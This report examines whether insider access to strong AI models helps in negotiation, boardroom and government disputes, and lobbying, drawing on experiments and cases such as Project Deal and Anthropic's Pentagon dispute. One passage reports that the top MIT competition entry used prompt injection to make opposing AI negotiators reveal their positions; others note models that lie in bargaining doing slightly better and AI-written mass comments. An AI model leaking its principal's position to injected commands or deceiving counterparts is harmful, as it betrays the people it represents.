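In a recent test against people with training, AI did better on price but not on a more complicated deal. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargain with GPT-5 by typed message. In one exercise, the students were selling a property and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 got an average of 60.3% of the sum being divided over 68 sessions. In the other, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated several terms, and the students had just received extra coaching in trading across issues. The students averaged 53.8% over 40 sessions, which was not reliably more than GPT-5's 46.2%.

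The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that such students negotiate about as well as professionals. But all the students in this study came from one business school, and OpenAI has since released models much stronger than GPT-5.

AI could also be good at increasing the total value of a deal to both sides. In another job negotiation, pairs of students reached deals worth an average of 87.4% of the maximum possible joint gain, while pairs of GPT-5 copies reached 96.0%. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 copies reached 80.0% without a scaffold and 90.3% with one for tracking what each side seemed to want and planning every round. The scaffold made little difference to GPT-5. A rival with a weaker model might therefore close part of the gap by building a good scaffold.

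Lying may help a little. When the models bargained with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share. This is only a correlation, and it relies on an AI judge to identify the lies.

Some models have been bad at using a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four models, including in six situations where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models made extreme offers and aimed for much the same result however much leverage they had. The paper also found that more capable models did not negotiate better. GPT-5's success against the students shows that a newer model can bargain well over a price, but that exercise didn't test whether it would use a better walk-away option well.

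### AI as an adviser

An executive is more likely to consult a model before a meeting than to let it negotiate for her, and people often don't make good use of its advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three, with help from a version of Gemini 2.5. Groups made up only of AI players achieved 59.5% of the maximum possible gains, compared with 53.7% for groups of unaided people.

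| How players could use the AI | Change in the group's gains (percentage points) | Share of players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, which suggested each move | 0.6 | 44% |
| Coach, which commented on the player's own plan | 2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate, which moved without asking | 8.4 | 19% |

Only the delegate seemed to help, but that result wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The adviser's proposals were better than the players' own, but players often changed or ignored them. Time pressure probably contributed, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI used about ten of them. An executive with a week to prepare could consider the advice properly. The game also gave everyone in a group the same AI, so it didn't measure the advantage a private adviser would give.

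In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 267 people a specialized AI coach, ChatGPT or a traditional handbook to prepare for a negotiation. Participants liked being able to rehearse with AI but often found its guidance wordy and fragmented. The experiment measured how prepared people were, not what terms they got.

An executive who delegates to AI has a reason to hide it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labeled as human offered an average of about 3.3 points to other players labeled as human and about 2.4 to players labeled as AI. The gap was similar, though smaller, when the label described a person delegating to AI instead of an AI agent. In agreements between two players, those labeled as human earned about 7 pence more.

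### When both sides use AI

When both sides use AI, careful instructions can matter a great deal. In an MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The negotiators bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The first report covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

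Friendly negotiators reached more deals but got less from each one, while assertive negotiators got more from their deals. The entry with the best combined results instructed the AI to work carefully through its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It reached a deal 81% of the time and got more for itself than about 93% of its competitors.

The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made the opposing AI reveal its bargaining position. A director would probably find such a message strange, but if she asked an AI assistant to answer her chief executive's messages, the assistant might reveal what she was willing to accept.

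Having a stronger model usually helps as well. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes, and more capable models generally got better prices. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when the buyer was GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when the seller was GPT-3.5. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker sellers earned up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equals. Those models are now old, and some made mistakes that a careful user would catch, such as paying $900 for an iPhone on a $500 budget.

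Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that general capability doesn't reliably predict which model gets the better deal. They ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones tended to get more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, for instance, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' best models. An insider's private model could therefore be better than a rival's at coding and still get the worse deal.

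How the models divided the gains depended most on how patient the researchers had told each side to be, which both sides knew. Capability mattered more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

AI negotiators also do not reliably get better terms from knowing what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models information about their partners' preferences. The models understood it early on but often conceded something the partner valued without asking for enough in return. The opening offers also strongly influenced the final agreement. A chief executive who tells her model everything she knows about a director would still need to check that its proposed concessions get her enough in return.

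### Would the losing side notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest test of a private advantage that the other side doesn't know about. For a week in December 2025, Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Their AI representatives then advertised, haggled and made deals on Slack without asking for approval.

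Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time, represented every employee. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus markets was real and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People represented by Opus got better terms than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

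Participants hardly seemed to notice a difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets, without saying which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

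With only 28 people, the experiment can't rule out that some of them could tell. But someone could easily miss it, because a person who sells a bike for $38 doesn't normally find out that a better negotiator would have got $65.

Telling Claude to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews. This is consistent with the MIT competition, because a brief request to "negotiate hard" is much less useful than the detailed instructions on how to prepare that entrants had time to test and improve.

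Project Deal probably overstates how easily an insider could get away with this in business. The participants were colleagues trading cheap second-hand goods, and none of them could intervene. A company negotiating a large contract would have lawyers check the terms and would usually ask what others had paid. Opus may have found better trading partners as well as bargaining better. Both models were also public, and the gap between a company's best and smallest models may be wider than the gap between its private and public ones.

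### Bargaining with suppliers

Walmart has for years used AI from a company called Pactum to negotiate contracts, mostly ones too small to interest its human buyers. According to ProcureCon Supply Chain's summary of a Harvard Business Review article, Walmart invited 100 small suppliers to the first trial, which covered things like shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached an agreement with 64% of them, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got an extra 35 days to pay.

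Pactum's own figures are higher. One of its founders told Fortune (2021) that a large customer such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% per deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports a later company claim of a 3% average gain from negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once. The article also reports that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.

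Nobody compared the chatbot with a skilled buyer negotiating with the same suppliers, so these figures don't show that it bargains better than one. Much of the saving may come from negotiating contracts that Walmart would otherwise have left alone. Walmart is also an enormous customer, and a small supplier may have no good alternative to it.

Pactum says more than 50 large companies manage $55 billion of spending through its software. But *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) describes buyers using such tools for non-critical purchases, and Pactum acknowledged in an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026) that major contracts and strategic suppliers still need human judgment.

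### What would skill be worth in a large deal?

In the computing example, suppose ordinary bargaining would split the gains evenly and a private model would get the AI company 60%, about GPT-5's share against the students. The value of that extra skill depends on the range of prices both sides would accept.

| Acceptable prices (millions) | Price at an even split | Price if the company gets 60% of the gains | Value of the extra skill |
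|---|---|---|---|
| $98 to $102 | $100 million | $99.6 million | $0.4 million |
| $90 to $110 | $100 million | $98 million | $2 million |
| $60 to $140 | $100 million | $92 million | $8 million |

Even a perfect negotiator can gain little if the range of prices both sides would accept is narrow. If that range is $98 million to $102 million, a company that buys at the lowest price saves only $2 million compared with paying the midpoint.

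A better walk-away option can be worth more than all this skill. In the earlier example, the price could fall anywhere from $90 million to $110 million. If another supplier offers the company the same computing for $100 million, the operator can charge at most that much, and an even split gives a price of $95 million. The company saves $5 million without bargaining any better. To get that price by skill alone, it would have had to take 75% of the original gains. The operator may hold out for more if it doesn't believe the rival offer.

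Walk-away options also affect which tactics work. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment in which showing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. An insider's model might therefore help more by finding another supplier than by writing a tougher email. It could contact dozens of suppliers at once, much as Walmart's chatbot does. If the model is good enough at programming, the company might also be able to build software it would otherwise have to buy, which would improve its bargaining position even if the model is a mediocre negotiator.

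Computing contracts probably leave little room for negotiating skill when several suppliers offer much the same thing, and more when only one supplier has chips available in time. Mergers can leave very large room because the two sides may value a company very differently. If both would accept any price from $10 billion to $15 billion, an extra 10% of that range is worth $500 million. But the sellers can hire bankers and look for another bidder, which would protect them better than clever replies to the buyer's messages.

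Agreements with governments cover many issues, such as price, security, permitted uses and early access to models, so AI could help find trades that benefit both sides. A government also has unusual alternatives to a deal, such as changing the rules, buying from a competitor, or declaring a company a supply chain risk, as happened to Anthropic. But a company may be the only supplier of a private model that the government badly wants, which gives the company bargaining power whether or not the model gives good advice.

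The chief executive's six opponents can vote no and keep a rule they already like, so they may not accept any version of her original plan. Her model would have to find a trade that made the whole package better than the present arrangement for at least two of them, and an independent chair might not be enough.

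## What has decided real contests between AI executives, boards and governments?

Chief executives of AI companies have fought with their boards and with governments, and lawsuits have made many of the emails, texts and private disagreements public. These records are good evidence of what each side wanted and what it could do to the other, but they are much less useful for finding out whether anyone asked an AI for advice.

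### Sam Altman's five days out of office

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's six directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. Removing the chief executive, Sam Altman, took four votes. Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman, were two of the six directors. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people who didn't work there: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

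Much of what we know about their decision comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner said the process began when he contacted her (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She also said he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied the documents behind the decision (*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

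On Friday, November 17, the board announced that it was dismissing Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider, on Sunday. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

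The four directors gave way during those five days, though nobody had outvoted them, because the employees could leave for Microsoft. That gave the staff an excellent alternative to a deal, while the board's alternative was to run a company with hardly anyone in it. Employees had motives besides loyalty to Altman. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk, and one former employee testified that she had signed because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted less on safety.

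### What did the directors know?

A chief executive can evidently keep directors uninformed without help from AI. Toner testified that she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

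The directors then did the same to him. According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that the dismissal took him completely by surprise and that the board barely explained it. Their secrecy mattered because they had no votes to spare. If each of the four had independently had a 90% chance of going through with it, the chance that all four did would have been 66%. At 80% each, it would have been 41%. Altman might therefore have saved his job with a little well-aimed persuasion, but only if he had suspected that the directors might dismiss him.

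Better forecasting would probably have helped the directors more. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the affair for OpenAI, found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. If they had foreseen the revolt, they could have talked to Microsoft first, found a lasting successor and prepared a fuller explanation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of the reasons (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

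An AI model from 2026 might well have warned the directors. The public models of 2023 were much less likely to, since GPT-4's advice did not help the average business owner in Kenya that year. A fuller explanation might not have persuaded the staff either. Murati, whose evidence the directors relied on, was privately supporting their decision while also discussing Altman's possible return with him. According to Fortune (2026), when he texted her asking whether things were "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad".

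### OpenAI and two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would get shares and run charitable programs. Investors wanted the change. If OpenAI didn't restructure in time, some could turn their investment into debt, and SoftBank could sharply reduce the amount it had agreed to invest.

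The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, could go to court to protect charitable assets. Former employees and legal scholars urged them to block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the deal, and in return they obtained several conditions:

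- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state.

The two attorneys general had leverage under the law, and OpenAI had a reason to settle because of its investors' deadlines. In the settlement, investors got ordinary shares without the old cap on their profits, in exchange for rights of control for the attorneys general. These rights may be weaker than they sound, because nearly the same people initially sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

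An AI adviser could have suggested a trade like this, though experienced lawyers could too. A better forecast of the officials' objections might have saved OpenAI the five months it spent on its first plan. Better arguments seem less likely to have preserved that plan, because the attorneys general had their own lawyers, plenty of critics to consult and no need to hurry.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

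The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, details what followed.

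Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

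Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of its designation on March 4. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft with the comment "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the department had relied on two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She also saw no basis for the fear of sabotage, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

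The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the department on September 25. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Lin's ruling stayed in effect because it concerned the other law.

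Meanwhile the department was replacing Claude. At the end of August it added ChatGPT and Grok to its internal AI portal, which already had Gemini (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). According to a Korean summary of BBC reporting, the department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, somewhat later than planned because Claude was built into so many of its systems (정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse thought a rehearing was likely, but the court had not announced a decision when he wrote in late November (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

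### Did having the best models help?

Anthropic had some of the world's strongest AI but couldn't get the Pentagon to accept two restrictions. Its staff may have had an unusually large private advantage, since most of them got access to an early version of Mythos in late February, around the time of Hegseth's ultimatum. This is some evidence against the idea that whoever has the best model can persuade a government to do anything.

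This case is weak evidence about the quality of AI advice, though. Nobody has shown that Amodei asked a model how to handle Hegseth. He also wasn't trying to keep the contract on whatever terms the department set, because Anthropic considered the two restrictions essential to its purpose and had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Even an excellent adviser might have told him that he couldn't keep both the contract and the restrictions.

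The models did have political value as products. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act makes sense only if the military badly wanted Claude. In April, while the designation was still in dispute, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. But the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Anthropic couldn't use that demand to get its terms accepted.

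Better advice might have mattered in a few places. Michael's last email suggests different wording could have settled the contract, though he may have been too optimistic about what Hegseth would sign. With a good forecast, Amodei might have known that a public refusal would bring punishment. But the publicity later helped him in California, where the judge ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

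In Washington, D.C., Anthropic was one judge's vote short of winning, so a better argument could in principle have changed the result. But the company didn't lack arguments. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen outside briefs supporting it in April, including some from former judges, retired officials and employees of OpenAI and Google, and one supporting the department. Producing more claims may sway a stranger in a 14-minute chat, but it didn't persuade the two judges who ruled against Anthropic.

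### How much could advice have changed?

| Contest | What mattered most | Better forecasts | A better plan | Better arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | Formal authority, secrecy | Could have warned Altman | Little use without a warning | Could have won him one director |
| Altman's return | Staff loyalty, money, Microsoft's offer | Could have warned the board of a revolt | Could have secured Microsoft and a successor first | Might have kept some staff |
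| OpenAI's restructuring | Charity law, investors' deadlines | Could have saved months | Could have found the final trade sooner | Unlikely to have saved the first plan |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Formal authority, rival suppliers, court rulings | Could have shown how serious the threat was | Might have found acceptable wording | Might have won one more judge |

The last three columns are guesses made with hindsight. The forecast that a losing side needed is easy to name once everyone knows what happened. A model advising OpenAI's directors in 2023 might also have given them ten other warnings that turned out to be wrong.

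The three cases are also a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous. They became famous because one side refused to give way, so they may be the contests in which persuasion works worst. If a chief executive used a private model to win over two directors before a vote, there might be no lawsuit, testimony or news story. Most of the events in the OpenAI cases also happened before models were as good at forecasting and persuasion as they were in 2026.

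Even so, much depended on what people could do if they didn't agree. OpenAI's staff could leave, the attorneys general could sue, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

### Do executives ask AI for this kind of advice?

Some AI executives use AI advice, at least for routine decisions. In August 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published five prompts that he uses with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. He uses one to predict what is likely to be on a particular person's mind before their next meeting, based on their past dealings, and another to estimate the probability that a product will launch on time. These are small examples of tailoring and forecasting, but they don't demonstrate a private advantage because customers could buy the same assistant.

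Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that it would be shameful if OpenAI weren't the first big company run by an AI chief executive. That is an ambition, and it doesn't show whether he already takes strategic advice from OpenAI's unreleased models.

The clearest example of an executive using AI in a fight over control is the dispute between Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, and Unknown Worlds, a studio it had bought. Krafton would owe up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well. Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying, and the company later removed the studio's leaders. In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against Krafton and ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive.

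The advice became public only because the studio's former owners sued. Altman has warned that a court could make OpenAI hand over users' ChatGPT conversations. An insider with enough authority over a private model might be able to prevent such disclosure by making sure the model keeps no record of what he asks.

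## How do AI companies lobby, and what does AI add?

Lobbying leaves a better record than private conversations with an AI adviser, because American companies have to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The filings list amounts and subjects but not tools, so they don't show whether a company used its own AI models to plan its lobbying.

### What the companies spend

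OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, and Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024. Both still spend far less than Meta or Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most of the 2025 figures below come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and Anthropic's comes from Quartz (2026). Meta's figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the other companies' figures for that quarter come from Fortune (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

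| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more that quarter than a year earlier.

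These totals include lobbying on subjects such as copyright, privacy and children's safety online, so they overstate what the companies spend on lobbying about AI regulation. But they leave out election spending and the lobbying of state governments, which have written much of that regulation.

The AI industry spends on elections mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterms. The money went to two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and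 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to a related nonprofit but barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

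AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest expense in a competitive November race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

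A super PAC can produce a high win rate by backing favorites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. These losses make the threat of such spending less frightening, and White thinks lawmakers' fear gave Fairshake much of its influence in Congress. The losses don't prove that the money had no effect, since a losing candidate might have done worse without it.

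### One law, from draft to passage

The law Bores had co-written was New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans before releasing them and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the entire text and replaced it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, which California had adopted that fall. A New York governor can offer to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers then amend it, which gave Hochul a great deal of power over the wording.

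The California text she borrowed had already changed in the companies' favor. In July 2025 the bill required outside audits of developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An amendment on September 5 removed that requirement. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the change made OpenAI's complaint about stifling innovation look even weaker. The following Monday, Anthropic became the first large AI company to support the bill, KQED reported. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta still opposed it.

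The San Francisco Public Press lists other concessions. Lawmakers cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets from safety reports, and limited the duty to report stolen code to thefts that caused physical harm. After Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Meta called it "a positive step".

Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that lawmakers let some companies publish less detailed safety information partly because the tech industry asked them to. This is the best-documented link between the industry and a particular change. The removal of audits is also in the companies' interests, but the timing alone doesn't show who caused it.

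In New York, legislators kept some of their bill. The table compares the version they passed with the final law, based on summaries by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (*New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a company a large developer | Computing used for training | Annual revenue above $500 million |
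| Safety plan | Published before a model's release | Published, but not necessarily before release |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |

California allows 15 days for incident reports, so New York's rule remained stricter on that point. The final law also created a state office to monitor AI.

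A 2025 article in the New York Law Journal says technology companies and others pressed their views aggressively and led Governor Hochul to soften New York's RAISE Act. But she went further than Tech:NYC, one of the main lobby groups, had asked. According to sources quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the group had preferred some of the bill's original wording to California's. Hochul may also have wanted New York's rules to match California's, and President Trump was then planning an executive order against state AI laws.

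Companies can evidently benefit in one state from concessions won in another. Once California had softened its text, New York's governor was able to copy it, along with the concessions. An adviser who foresaw this would have told a company to put much of its effort into California, even if New York's bill looked more threatening.

### Which parts of the work can AI do?

Much of lobbying is reading. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and the states have many more. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay had OpenAI models judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies, then write letters asking the sponsors of relevant bills for changes. The newer model, GPT-3.5, judged relevance better than calling every bill irrelevant would have, while its predecessor did worse. Models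 are much better now and can track bills easily.

Finding the pivotal person is harder, at least when it isn't obvious who that is. A model that predicts votes well may still fail to identify what would change a legislator's vote. In New York, the governor obviously mattered most, so it was more useful to learn what she would accept. Her private conversations probably revealed more about that than any public record.

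AI may help lobbyists most with the text of bills. It can write twenty versions of an amendment, check each against existing law, and find one that sounds harmless but removes a duty the company dislikes. Busy legislators can easily miss such details. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, couldn't recall key details of last-minute changes to its whistleblower protections. A model could have explained those changes to him in minutes, so this use of AI helps a careful legislator as much as a lobbyist if the legislator has time to ask before the vote.

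AI has less room to give an advantage in testimony. When the California committee considered the amended SB 53, it heard two witnesses for the bill and two against, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). AI can improve a two-minute speech and prepare the witness for questions, but two minutes is too short to make the dozens of claims that helped AI persuade people in typed conversations.

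### Twenty thousand comments

Written comments have no such limit. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its proposals usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails sent through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The board rejected the fees 7 to 5, so two switched votes would have reversed the result.

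The agency's cybersecurity staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two had sent the messages and three knew nothing about them. These details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

Even if those five people were a random sample of all the senders, the share of unauthorized messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because someone surprised by the agency's question may be more likely to reply. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. A 4% response rate would produce 20,000 genuine messages, so the number of messages alone doesn't prove that anyone faked some of them.

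It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick offers AI help with writing individual letters, which would make a mass campaign harder to recognize, but the company didn't answer the newspaper's questions. The consultant who ran the campaign wouldn't say who had paid for it.

People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The board was under other pressure too. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the fees, about 250 people joined the meeting, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The margin was two votes, so any of these might have been enough to change the result.

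The agency said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion about the messages. Environmental advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. CleanTechnica (2026) reports similar allegations about CiviClick in disputes over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

The campaign didn't need a private model. Anyone could hire CiviClick, and even a mediocre model can write a short complaint about the price of a water heater. An insider's unreleased model might write more convincing letters, but if a campaign invents the senders, its greatest risk is that officials will phone the people named in the letters. This kind of influence is therefore a poor use of a private model. It may still harm everyone else, because officials who stop trusting the messages they receive may pay more attention to lobbyists they know.

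### What does lobbying achieve?

Political scientists have long doubted that lobbyists spend most of their time changing minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them. A legislator cares about several issues but has limited time and staff. Lobbyists' research, political intelligence and drafting let her do more on an issue without changing what she wants. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with allies, who would seem to need no persuading.

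Suppose a legislator has 100 staff hours and three bills that each need 50. She works on the two she cares about most and sets aside the third, which is about AI. If a lobbyist does 50 hours of work on the AI bill, all three can go ahead.

Cheaper AI lets a company offer this help to far more legislators, but it also makes the help less valuable. If a public model cuts the work on each bill to 10 hours, the legislator can do all three with 70 hours left over and no longer needs the lobbyist. The company's help would then be most valuable where it included something her own model lacked, such as knowledge of how a proposed rule would affect unreleased AI. The number of favors she can ask of colleagues and the hours a committee has for hearings would still be limited.

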